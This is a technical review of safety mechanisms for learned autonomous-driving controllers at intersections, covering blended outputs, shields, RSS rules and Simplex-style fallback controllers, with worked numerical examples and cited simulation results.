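These are the strongest tests of any weighted output on a real vehicle. If the tests were independent, fourteen successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level, so confidence in the method has to come mostly from the proof and the quality of the model. The limits were also fixed boundaries on a map, unlike other vehicles, which move and have drivers who react.

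### When the two controllers push against each other

In the altitude test, the aircraft bobbed gently while the pilot pushed towards the limit, because ε kept rising and falling. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup controller more weight near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control there. A self-driving car has no pilot, so its designer could make that change.

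van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, a paper that shares two authors with the F-16 work, make this behaviour their main criticism of the blend. In their simplest simulation, a vehicle on a line must not pass a certain point. The main controller always pushes towards the point and the backup controller always pushes away from it, equally hard. The blend kept the vehicle safe but made it oscillate near the point. In a simulation of an aircraft beside a boundary, the weight swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled from side to side.

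This probably follows from the formula. The two pushes cancel at ε = 0.5. The backup controller's push is stronger slightly closer to the point, and the main controller's is stronger slightly further away. When the vehicle moves slowly, ε depends almost entirely on its position, so the combined push acts like a spring with hardly any friction.

The evidence on smoothness is mixed. In the 2022 racing-drone paper, a simulated pendulum oscillated near its limit under a filter that solves an optimization, while the blend was smooth. The pendulum's backup controller reacted to speed as well as position, which supplies the missing damping. Averaging therefore does not guarantee smoothness, which depends on the backup controller and the tuning.

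Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object more broadly that a state-dependent weight is hard to certify. They note that conflicting commands can cancel or create unintended resting points. The car in the table has such a point at a margin of 6.9 m, where ε is 0.75 and the weighted average of the network's +1 and the rule's −3 is zero. If the car is standing still with a smaller margin, the averaged command is to brake even though the network's command is to accelerate, so the car doesn't move. The short proof answers only part of this objection, because it shows that the vehicle stays in the safe set but not that it makes progress.

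The remedy that van Wijk and colleagues propose is to give the backup controller the smallest share that is sufficient at each moment. They require that the margin never shrink faster than a rate proportional to its size, αh, and check this condition along the whole simulated backup path. For each condition, the largest permitted network weight is

ε = (slack under the rule) / (slack under the rule − slack under the network)

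where the rule is the backup controller and slack means how comfortably a command meets the condition. The formula applies when the rule has more slack than the network, and the smallest result, capped at 1, is the weight. It has the same form as the earlier bound on ε.

If the car in front of the line is moving at 12 m/s with a margin of 4 m, and α is 1 per second, the margin may shrink at no more than 4 m/s. Full braking would keep the margin constant, and a network command of +1 m/s² would shrink it at 16 m/s. ε is therefore 4/16 = 0.25, and the car brakes at 2 m/s². If the network already brakes at 2.5 m/s², the margin shrinks at only 2 m/s, so ε is 1. The exponential formula would set ε to 0.55 in both cases because it does not depend on the network's command.

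This removed the oscillations in both simulations. It requires more computation than the exponential formula, but for the eight-dimensional aircraft model it solves 24 equations at each step, compared with 72 for a filter based on optimization. Van Wijk and colleagues have not reported flight tests of it.

For a car that chooses only its acceleration, using the largest sufficient ε makes a blend almost the same as a shield. Every command between the network's and the rule's is a weighted average of the two for some ε, so the largest sufficient ε moves the network's command toward the rule's only as far as necessary. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that their method and the optimizing filter are equivalent in the one-dimensional simulation.

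### Margin-based weights at a crossing

Unlike a fixed boundary, a crossing can be passed safely in two ways, before or after the other vehicle, and the margin usually reflects only one of them. In the example where another vehicle occupies the conflict point from 2.8 to 3.4 s, a network command of +1 m/s² would take the car through first. If the backup is full braking, however, it works only during the first 1.1 s of this acceleration. A car that braked later would arrive while the other vehicle was still there. The blend therefore lowers ε until the car yields, even though the network's plan was safe.

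*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three filters that depend on backup controllers and identifies an underappreciated weakness in all of them: they evaluate the main policy short-sightedly, through the backup manoeuvre. The one advantage of this at a crossing is that the car always keeps the option of braking, so the average cannot fall between passing first and passing second.

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, acknowledge that the blend can be too cautious near the edge of the set of safe states and that several vehicles using it can deadlock. They address this with a backup that begins with a manoeuvre. One version continues the pilot's current command for a short time and then stops, and another moves out of the way first. They prove that with a suitably timed manoeuvre the set of safe states is at least as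 large as before. A car at the crossing could likewise use "keep accelerating until clear, then slow down" as its backup, which would let it pass first.

The test used two small drones flying towards each other, one of which moved aside while the other carried on. Each drone had to know which manoeuvre the other was using. Cars at an intersection would need the same information, so in effect they would have to agree on who goes first before either could compute its margin.

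No one appears to have tested a margin-based weight at a road intersection. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) comes closest. It applies a filter, not a weighted average, to a learned policy at a simulated four-way crossing without signals. Without the filter, the policy had collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. In an example with three vehicles, the filter slowed one of them and prevented the crash.

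Wu and colleagues' simulator would be a convenient place for the missing test, because it gives every car its neighbours' exact positions and speeds. The drones' backup manoeuvres ended with the drone at rest, but cars in this simulator cannot drive below 6 m/s, so their backup manoeuvres would have to end with the car safely past the conflict point. The program would have to simulate every neighbour until then.

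## Shielding: changing only the commands that fail a check

A shield checks each command from the network and changes only those that fail, so there is no averaging weight to choose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish three forms of shielding in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Masking removes the unsafe options before the network chooses. Replacement lets the network choose from all options, then swaps an unsafe command for a safe one. Projection moves an unsafe command to the nearest safe one.

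In the earlier example, where the safe commands run from −3 to −2 m/s² and the network commands +1, projection executes −2. Replacement executes −3 if the substitute is full braking, or any value between −3 and −2 if the program picks a safe command at random. A network command of −2.5 passes the check, so neither form changes it.

Masking is simplest when the network picks from a short list. If the list is −3, −1, 0 and +1, only −3 remains. For a continuous range of commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the network's whole range into the safe range. The network's output then marks a position within the safe range, so +1, which lies two thirds of the way from −3 to +3, becomes −2.33, two thirds of the way from −3 to −2. (Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre, which is not the case here, so the masking row below is only an illustration.)

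| Method | Executed if the network commands +1 | Executed if the network commands −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted output, ε = 0.5, rule at −3 | −1 | −2.75 |
| Masking by compression | −2.33 | −2.92 |
| Replacement by full braking | −3 | −2.5 |
| Projection | −2 | −2.5 |

The weighted output alters both commands and brakes too little in the first case.

### The nearest safe command

Projection solves a small optimization problem at every step. For a car that chooses only its acceleration, the problem is:

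minimise (a − a_network)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h and −3 ≤ a ≤ 3

*Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) gives the general form, where h is the safety margin. h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available command satisfies the first condition. That condition limits how fast the car may approach the edge of the safe states, and the limit gets lower as the car gets closer. Van Wijk and colleagues place the same limit on their blend.

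Take the earlier case of a car at 12 m/s, 4 m behind a car that holds its speed at 8 m/s. A suitable margin is the gap minus the distance the car needs to lose the speed difference w at full braking:

h = gap − w²/6 = 4 − 2.67 = 1.33 m

This margin changes at the rate −w · (a + 3)/3. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ −2, so the shield changes a command of +1 m/s² to −2 m/s² and leaves a command of −2.5 m/s² unchanged. If the network kept commanding +1 m/s², the braking would rise to about 2.2 m/s² and then ease off as the speeds converged. The cars would end up almost touching, so a practical margin would also subtract a minimum gap.

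Finding a valid h is the difficult part. The gap alone is not a valid h. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 10 m/s would pass a gap-based check until it was 10 m away, but it needs 16.7 m to stop. The check would then require more braking than the car can deliver, so the optimization would have no solution.

The constant α determines how early the shield acts. If the speed difference is 4 m/s and the network commands +1 m/s², a shield with α = 1 first intervenes at a gap of 8 m, and one with α = 5 at 3.7 m. The later shield leaves more of the network's commands unchanged but has to brake more abruptly. In the extreme case, a shield waits until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then switches to the strongest avoiding command. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports that this leads to jittery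 motion. A single switch from +1 to −3 m/s² adds 1,600 to the sum of squared jerk.

A small α has the opposite fault of changing commands that are not yet dangerous. In the example, the car could follow the network's +1 for another tenth of a second and still avoid the collision by braking fully. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler write in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) that industry often avoids such filters because they might alter a carefully tuned controller in normal operation. Their filter, designed for a power converter, stays inactive throughout a region the designer specifies.

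Like the margin-based weights, the barrier condition usually reflects only one of the two ways through a crossing. A shield that instead searched both safe ranges from the earlier crossing example, −3 to −0.69 and 0.51 to 3 m/s², for the nearest safe command would never execute the fatal average of zero. But it would change a network command of 0 to +0.51 and a command of −0.1 to −0.69, so a small change in the network's output would decide which car goes first.

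### Which form works best

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three forms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five reinforcement-learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. No shielded run violated the safety limits, while the unshielded networks still violated them after training had converged. On the drone task, replacing unsafe commands with randomly drawn safe ones produced the highest average reward and required the least intervention.

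Projection did worse partly because it puts the system at the boundary of what is safe, where few safe commands may remain at the next step. Small numerical errors can then leave the optimization without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a similar predictive controller.

This ranking may not hold for driving. Neither task involved other agents, and both rewarded staying near a resting point, where an unnecessarily strong correction probably does little harm. Braking fully whenever a command fails the check slows the car and makes the ride less comfortable. Krasowski and colleagues' survey mentions only two comparisons in driving. In one, masking learned slightly faster than projection. In the other, masking reached the goal less often, possibly because its network had only three actions to choose from.

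### What the check has to know

A shield can guarantee safety only if its model covers everything the real vehicle and its surroundings might do. The model may be simpler than reality, but its simplifications must overestimate the danger, so the check may reject some safe commands but never accepts an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues add that the sensors need a guarantee too, since a shield that receives a wrong position checks the wrong situation.

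Other drivers are the hardest part to model. In the car-following example, the shield's calculation used a constant speed for the car ahead. If that car might brake to a stop at 3 m/s², the gap has to be at least 13.3 m, because the rear car needs 24 m to stop and the front car needs only 10.7 m. With a gap of 4 m, the rear car would be outside the safe set, and no command could guarantee safety.

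Exact worst-case calculations also take a lot of computation. Reachability analysis computes all the states from which a collision is unavoidable if everything outside the car's control goes as badly as possible. Krasowski and colleagues put its practical limit at about four state variables, and the positions and speeds of two cars already make four. Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the result for a rocket with six state variables, but the check then relies on a network whose errors someone has to bound.

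Cautious assumptions can leave a car waiting indefinitely. Suppose a stationary car has to travel 12 m to clear a junction, which takes 2.8 s if it accelerates at 3 m/s². Cars on the other road pass at 13 m/s, 45 m apart. If the shield treats their speed as constant, the next one covers 37 m in that time, and the waiting car may go. If the shield allows for them accelerating at 3 m/s², the next one could cover 49 m, and the waiting car has to stay. Every later gap is the same, so the car waits until the traffic ends.

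Several shielded cars can also block one another. *CoSafe* (2026) defines a deadlock as a circular chain in which the road each car needs is occupied or claimed by the next. A shield that checks each car separately does not intervene, because every car in the chain is stationary and so passes the collision check. *CoSafe* adds a check that examines all the automated cars together.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

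One way to limit this caution is to assume that other road users behave within stated limits, rather than assuming the worst. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formal rules about distances and right of way that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced in 2017, makes this assumption. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, describe the aim of RSS as never causing a collision, which is weaker than never being in one. RSS's principles include not hitting anyone from behind, taking care where visibility is limited, and not taking right of way that others haven't given.

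Wang and colleagues, who work in Karlsruhe, turn these principles into conditions for a car that has to yield at a crossing. At least one of the following must hold at all times:

- The car can still stop before the conflict zone.
- The car can pass first without forcing the priority vehicle to brake harder than gently.
- The car can clear the zone at least 0.5 s before the priority vehicle could reach it, even if that vehicle accelerates as hard as the rules assume.

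At 10 m/s and with braking of up to 3 m/s², the first condition holds until the car is 16.7 m from the zone. Once the car is closer than that, it has to be able to pass first. Unlike a margin based only on braking, these rules allow for both stopping and passing first.

Wang and colleagues chose the half second after examining 4,057 recorded crossings, in which 81.4% of drivers left more time than that. In other recordings, covering 11,081 intersection crossings, drivers broke the rules' assumptions 17.1% of the time by taking the right of way in a manner that RSS forbids. A car that follows RSS therefore has to allow for such behaviour from others, and it will decline some gaps that human drivers accept.

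Parked cars and buildings can make the conditions impossible to satisfy. The rules require the car to assume that a priority vehicle is hidden just out of view, so it can't establish that passing is safe, and it can't see any further from behind the stop line. Wang and colleagues resolve this by letting the car creep forward at about 1 m/s, into the conflict zone if necessary. They regard creeping as compatible with RSS, but a car inside the zone can no longer stop before it. The exception may be sensible, but it weakens the claim that the driving is provably safe.

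### Shields at simulated intersections

The clearest test of an RSS shield is *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, in which Zhang, Kacem and colleagues in Munich trained a network to cross a four-way intersection where drivers yield to traffic from the right. The network could drive at up to 5 m/s, drive at 1 m/s or brake. During training and testing, a checker based on RSS replaced either driving choice with braking whenever the situation was dangerous. Training lasted about 20,000 episodes and each test 2,000.

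The best network without the checker collided in 2.9% of test episodes and completed the rest. With the checker there were no collisions, but 3.6% of episodes ran past the 60-second limit. Training with a small penalty for each step in which the checker intervened reduced these time-outs to 1.4%. The share of crossings that broke the right-of-way rule also fell, from 9.6% to 2.6%.

Using the penalty without the replacement was harmful. That network collided in 11.7% of episodes, apparently because, once it was past the stop line, driving on ended the penalties sooner than waiting. Zero collisions in 2,000 episodes is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15% at the 95% confidence level, and the other simulated drivers all obeyed the priority rule. Zhang and colleagues report no crossing times, so the only evidence of delay is the number of time-outs. They also never added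 the checker to a network trained without it, so its effects on training and on driving cannot be separated.

Wang and colleagues tested a method closer to masking. Their RSS conditions determine when the car may pass, and a learned policy chooses only how to approach: fast, with ordinary braking or with early braking. The policy imitates human drivers, but it is a linear formula, not a neural network. It scores each approach on features such as progress, comfort and risk, which a program estimates by simulating many possible futures.

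Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with two fixed ones at an intersection with severely blocked views, in simulations built from 824 recorded vehicles. The policy that always approached with ordinary braking averaged 5.33 m/s and braked very hard in 2.5% of cases. The policy that always approached fast averaged 5.86 m/s and braked very hard in 30.3% of cases. The learned policy averaged 5.66 m/s and braked very hard in 7.3% of cases. The choice of policy therefore still affects speed and braking when the safety rules are the same. Wang and colleagues don't give a collision rate for each policy. They report an average of 0.05 collisions per simulation run among all vehicles, which they attribute mostly to errors at the edges of the recordings.

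Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, measured the downside of caution most directly. Their network controlled acceleration and steering among ten other cars, and a distance-based barrier function projected its commands. Each version drove 600 test episodes, divided equally among left turns, right turns and going straight. An episode counted as frozen if it took more than 20 s.

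| Version | Collisions | Frozen | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 1.2% | 7.82 |
| Shield on every command | 2.8% | 27.8% | 6.79 |
| Shield with exceptions | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.77 |

When going straight, the car with the permanent shield froze in 48% of episodes. The version with exceptions trains several value functions and uses their predictions to estimate how uncertain the situation is. Greater uncertainty tightens the barrier condition and makes it harder for the network to override the shield. For example, if the current uncertainty is higher than 80% of recent readings, more than 80% of the value functions must rate the network's command above the shield's before the car executes it.

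The exceptions appear to be worthwhile. In 600 episodes, the permanent shield had 17 collisions and froze the car 167 times, while the shield with exceptions had 22 collisions and froze it 28 times. The difference in collisions could easily be chance. However, the shield's guarantee no longer holds if the car may execute a command that failed the check. Some of the permanent shield's freezing may also come from the test itself, because Yu and colleagues applied that shield to a network that had learned with the exceptions in place.

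The permanent shield should have prevented every collision if its guarantee had held. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition covers only a single step, ignores changes in the other vehicles' motion, and can require more than the car can do. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) provides evidence that one-step conditions are a weakness. Of the several shields it tested on unsafe pre-trained policies, one with a one-step condition allowed collisions despite using exact vehicle outlines, whereas one with approximate outlines and a condition that looked further ahead allowed none.

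The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* eliminated all collisions at a simulated crossing but also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the 2025 design with a learned correction for errors in the barrier function's vehicle model. They report a better balance of safety and efficiency than earlier methods, including in unfamiliar traffic.

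### Whether the network comes to depend on the shield

A shield used during training can keep the network from learning to avoid bad commands. Suppose the network commands +1 and the shield executes −2 instead. The car avoids the crash and the network still receives the reward, so training does little to teach it to brake. Removing the shield later could then be dangerous.

Experiments show that a network can come to depend on its shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), networks learned to play a snake game with and without a shield. The shielded networks scored higher during training, but when all of them played without a shield, the one trained without it did best. A penalty of 100 points for each blocked move did not remove the difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise warns that a network will rely too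 heavily on a shield that is suddenly switched off. It proposes gradually lowering the probability that the shield is applied, so that the network begins to receive penalties for its own mistakes.

A network trained without a shield may not learn to avoid unsafe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unshielded network in a simulated grid with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

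Other results suggest that dependence on the shield is avoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) trained a network to control a drifting car and found that the filter made fewer corrections as training went on. *CBF-RL* (2025) combined a shield with a reward for commands that needed no correction. The resulting policy let a real robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs with the shield removed. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), which used a simulated four-way intersection, applies the barrier condition only as a training reward. A network trained this way may drive more safely, but no check stops it when it makes a mistake.

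The disagreement is probably due largely to what the network learns about the shield's interventions. A fixed penalty shows the network only that something was wrong, while a reward based on the barrier function also shows how far a command was from acceptable. But the tasks differ too much to establish this, and the snake game is very unlike driving.

A network's dependence on its shield matters less if the car keeps the shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a suitable shield need not reduce the performance a network can reach, provided the same shield operates afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same shield in training and deployment as critical, because the network learns to avoid commands that the shield would override. If an engineer later changed the shield's braking limit or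 its assumptions about other drivers, the network would therefore be driving under different conditions from those it was trained in.

An imitation network such as Wu and colleagues' learns without a shield. If a shield is added only on the road, frequent corrections could carry the car into situations missing from the network's training data. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses this by alternating ordinary imitation with training towards the shield's corrected commands, using a fixed set of recordings. Wu and colleagues could do the same in their simulator. The car would still need the shield on the road, because training towards safe commands does not guarantee that the network will produce them.

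## Fallback controllers: handing over the whole command

A fallback controller takes over the whole command when a monitor flags the network as unsafe or unreliable. The network drives alone until the switch, then has no influence until the monitor returns control.

### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement comes from control engineering. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* and which Crenshaw (2008) describes in a University of Illinois dissertation. It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with one that is simple enough for engineers to prove safe, though it may be slow or rough. A monitor selects which of them acts.

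The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after one more step of the complex controller's command, not whether that command is a good one. If the check passes, the complex controller continues; otherwise, the simple one takes over at once. Each step then starts and ends in a state from which the simple controller can recover.

Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s must stop before a line. Full braking at 3 m/s² stops it in 24 m, but if the monitor allowed the network one more 0.1 s step at 25 m from the line, braking could start too late. If the network commanded +3 m/s² during that step, the car would advance 1.2 m and reach 12.3 m/s, from which it needs 25.2 m to stop. To be safe against any network command, the monitor has to hand over control at 26.4 m.

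This argument is attractive because it holds regardless of the network's quality. But it requires a simple controller that provably works from every state in which the monitor relies on it. Nobody has proved this for Wu and colleagues' rule, so using that rule as the fallback would not by itself guarantee safety.

A monitor can also hand over because the complex controller seems unreliable, even if no danger is near. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) developed a version called RSimplex, which switches when the system approaches the edge of its safe states or when a separate monitor detects too much uncertainty. The second trigger matters for neural networks, which are most likely to make mistakes in situations unlike their training data.

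### A left turn across oncoming traffic

*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) is the fallback study closest to the intersection problem. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a self-driving car approaches a crossing from the south and turns left. Another car comes from the north, drives straight on and has priority. Aksjonov and Kyrki switched off this second car's ability to yield, so the turning car has to avoid the collision by itself.

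The network receives the positions and speeds of both cars and controls the throttle. It can slow the car by easing off the throttle, but only the fallback, a conventional feedback controller, can brake. Another conventional controller steers.

At each step, the monitor estimates how long each car will take to reach the conflict point:

time to reach = distance to the conflict point / speed

If the turning car is 12 m away at 6 m/s and the oncoming car is 20 m away at 8 m/s, the times are 2 s and 2.5 s. The monitor compares the difference, here 0.5 s, with a threshold. If the difference is large enough, the turning car may go first. Otherwise the monitor calculates the distance the car needs to slow from its present speed vᵢ to a final speed v_f:

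d_safe = (v_f² − vᵢ²) / (2a)

For a full stop, v_f is zero and a, which is negative, is the hardest deceleration the designer wants. At a speed of 6 m/s with a = −5 m/s², d_safe is 3.6 m. The network therefore keeps control for roughly another second, in which it can slow down and let the other car pass. If it has not done so when the car is 3.6 m from its stopping place, which is just before the conflict point, the emergency brake takes over.

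One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, which would make the car brake while it is still far away. But the intended order is clear because Aksjonov and Kyrki also describe d_safe as the distance from which the car must always brake.

The network trained with reinforcement learning for 1.2 million time steps. Four of the five parts of its reward concerned speed, position in the lane, and forward and sideways acceleration. The fifth was a penalty of −25 for every step in which the fallback was active. If training used the simulator's rate of 50 steps per second, one second of emergency braking reduced the total reward by 1,250 points. Because the fallback acted during training, the network could learn from its mistakes without crashing.

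Aksjonov and Kyrki present three test runs of the trained network. In the first, the oncoming car arrived late and the turning car went ahead of it, driving well below the 25 km/h speed limit. In the second, the turning car slowed down and passed behind the other car without stopping. In the third, it stopped briefly and then drove on. The fallback did not brake in any of the runs.

They then trained a second network without the −25 penalty. In the one run they showed where it had to yield, it did not slow down enough, so the emergency brake intervened and the car came to a full stop, braking less comfortably than with the first network. The second network apparently relied on the fallback to yield. The comparison suggests that the reward should account for the fallback, but both versions stopped when they yielded to a car that arrived at an awkward moment, and the gain was mainly a gentler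 stop.

Four runs with a single other car demonstrate the method but hardly test it. None ended in a collision, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level. The fallback acted in only one run, so the study provides more evidence about training than about emergency handovers. Aksjonov and Kyrki acknowledge that the scenario is simple and that the method depends on an accurate fallback and switching rule.

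### Safety cages

A rule can also set a minimum amount of braking and leave the rest to the network. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, did this for a car following another on a motorway. Their "safety cages" use two measures. One is the time to collision C, and the other is the time headway H, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed. Each measure gives a braking value between 0 (none) and 1 (full), with both times in seconds:

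| Risk | Braking from headway | Braking from time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 if H > 1.6 | 0 if C > 2.5 |
| Moderate | 1 − 0.5H if 1.0 < H ≤ 1.6 | 1.25 − 0.5C if 1.5 < C ≤ 2.5 |
| High | 1.5 − H if 0.5 < H ≤ 1.0 | 2 − C if 1.0 < C ≤ 1.5 |
| Highest | 1 if H ≤ 0.5 | 1 if C ≤ 1.0 |

The car applies the largest of three numbers, the two cage values and the network's own braking:

b = max(b_H, b_C, b_network)

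Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s, 24 m behind another car travelling at 20 m/s. The headway is 0.8 s, which requires a braking value of 0.7. The time to collision is 2.4 s, which requires only 0.05. If the network brakes at 0.1, the cages raise the braking to 0.7, whereas an equal average of 0.1 and 0.7 would give 0.4. If the network brakes at 0.8, the cages leave its command unchanged. The network can therefore brake harder than the rule but never more gently. Jiang and colleagues' 2020 formula did the opposite and chose the gentler of two braking commands.

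Kuutti and colleagues trained networks by reinforcement learning with and without the cages, for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each. Their main network crashed 30 times during training without cages and never with them. Penalizing the network by 0.1 for each step in which it breached a cage made it learn faster, but the networks all ended up with about the same reward.

Kuutti and colleagues switched the cages off during testing to find out what the networks had learned. The main networks had no collisions in ten hours of simulated driving, whether or not they had trained with cages. The network trained with cages had a longer minimum headway than the other (1.69 s against 1.53 s), but a slightly shorter minimum distance (13.4 m against 15.3 m).

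The result was far clearer for a deliberately weakened network, with one hidden layer and no memory of earlier steps. It crashed in all 120 test runs when trained without cages and in none when trained with them, although its headway once fell to 0.79 s. The cage-trained network also avoided collisions when the lead car was controlled by another network trained to provoke them. The effect of training with cages lasted after they were removed, unlike that of training with shields in the snake game.

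These results give little evidence of how well the cages would protect a bad driver on the road, because the cages were switched off in every test after training. Kuutti and colleagues also report only one network of each kind, and reinforcement learning can produce very different drivers from different random starting points. The cages measure danger only from the car ahead in the same lane, so they would need new measures for crossing traffic.

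### FusionAssurance: a controller that is always on

*Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes FusionAssurance, a planner tested in CARLA. It resembles a fallback but does not switch between controllers. A network plans a path, and a conventional controller turns the path into driving commands. The controller uses model predictive control, repeatedly simulating the next few moments and choosing the commands with the lowest total penalty. Obstacles add to the penalty through a potential field, an imaginary force that grows stronger as the car gets nearer.

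Zhou and colleagues report that, in a range of CARLA scenarios, the planner handled situations that were missing from the network's training data and others where the network failed to generalise.

The method is closer to a weighted output than to a fallback. Like the average, it balances a penalty for departing from the network's plan against a second penalty, but here the second penalty grows near an obstacle. The network's influence therefore shrinks where it is most dangerous, but there is no threshold at which it disappears.

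### A rule-based fallback in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a fallback switch on a real car. They trained a network to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The network plans a trajectory, which is the car's positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A rule-based layer then checks whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, whether it would break traffic rules such as right of way, and whether it would bring the car too close to where other road users are likely to be.

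If the trajectory passes, the car follows it unchanged. If it fails, the layer generates alternatives that keep a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and executes the remaining one closest to the network's plan. The rules replace the whole trajectory, as a fallback does, but like a shield they keep the car as close to the network's plan as the alternatives allow.

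Vitelli and colleagues replayed recorded traffic in a simulator, where other vehicles could brake for the car but not steer around it. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Network alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback removed 95% of the collisions, which include passing within 5 cm of a road edge. It also made passive driving 29.5% more common, where passive driving means being behind the recorded human driver and more than 5 m/s slower. Even networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few safety problems with the fallback switched on, so its benefit did not depend on a good network.

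The fall in uncomfortable braking is surprising, since switching has a reputation for roughness. It probably happened because the network by itself braked abruptly about once every three miles, and because the alternatives are complete trajectories that have to satisfy limits on acceleration and jerk. Switching to one of these is much smoother than switching to full braking.

The interventions often had mundane causes. The network cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were the size of ordinary cars. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which Vitelli and colleagues attribute to artificial disturbances in its training data.

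The car drove more than 150 miles on public roads in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, which shows how often a learned driver of that period failed the checks in real traffic. The distance is too short to confirm the safety figures from simulation, because the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would produce only about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles.

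### Switching against blending

The main advantage of a switch is that it applies the rule's braking in full, so the car can start braking later and still avoid a collision. In the earlier example, the car is 30 m from the conflict point at 10 m/s, and another vehicle occupies that point from 2.8 to 3.4 s. Suppose the network keeps coasting, which would lead to a collision, and the rule changes from zero to full braking when it detects the danger. With a fallback, the car passes safely behind the other vehicle if the rule calls for braking within 1.77 s. With a weighted output at ε = 0.5, the car brakes at only 1.5 m/s², so the rule must call for braking within 1.09 s.

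A switch also never executes an average of the commands for passing first and passing second, but it can approach that average over time if control switches back and forth rapidly. Suppose one step of braking clears the monitor's alarm and one step of the network's driving triggers it again. The car then alternates between −3 and +1 m/s² every tenth of a second. Its average acceleration is −1 m/s², the same as that of a weighted output at ε = 0.5, but ten changes in a second add 16,000 to the sum of squared jerk, while holding a steady −1 m/s² adds nothing.

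The usual way to prevent repeated switching between the controllers is to use two thresholds. For example, the fallback could take over when the time to collision drops below 2 s and return control only when it exceeds 3 s. The drawback is that the fallback keeps driving after the danger has passed. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), on motion planning for mobile robots, instead trains the switching module to keep the robot safe with as few transitions as possible between the learned policy and the conventional planner. This reduces switching, but part of the monitor is then learned, which makes it harder to verify than a threshold.

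Blending can also soften a single handover. Suppose a car at 12 m/s goes from a network command of +1 m/s² to full braking, with ε falling from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in successive steps. The acceleration drops to 0, −1, −2 and then −3 m/s². This adds 400 to the sum of squared jerk, compared with 1,600 for an immediate switch, but the car needs 26.4 m to stop instead of 24 m. A monitor that starts the handover 2.4 m earlier can therefore get most of the smoothness and still stop the car in time. For a car with a trustworthy rule, this seems a better use of averaging than a permanent weight of 0.5.

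#### Switching too early or too late

Switching to the fallback early loses the benefit of the network's driving. In the crossing example, a network that commands +1 m/s² reaches the conflict point after 2.65 s and passes first. If the monitor hands control to the fallback from the start and the fallback brakes to a halt, the car stops 13.3 m short of that point. If it then accelerates as hard as it can, it reaches the conflict point after about 6.3 s. A fallback that planned ahead would lose less time than one that only brakes.

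Switching to the fallback late can be worse than not switching at all. Suppose the monitor lets the same network drive for 1.5 s and then raises a false alarm. The car is then 13.9 m from the conflict point and moving at 11.5 m/s. Full braking makes it arrive after 3.0 s, in the middle of the interval when the other vehicle is there. Without the fallback, it would have passed safely. Aksjonov and Kyrki's emergency brake has this weakness in principle, because a car that is already going first may be too close to stop.

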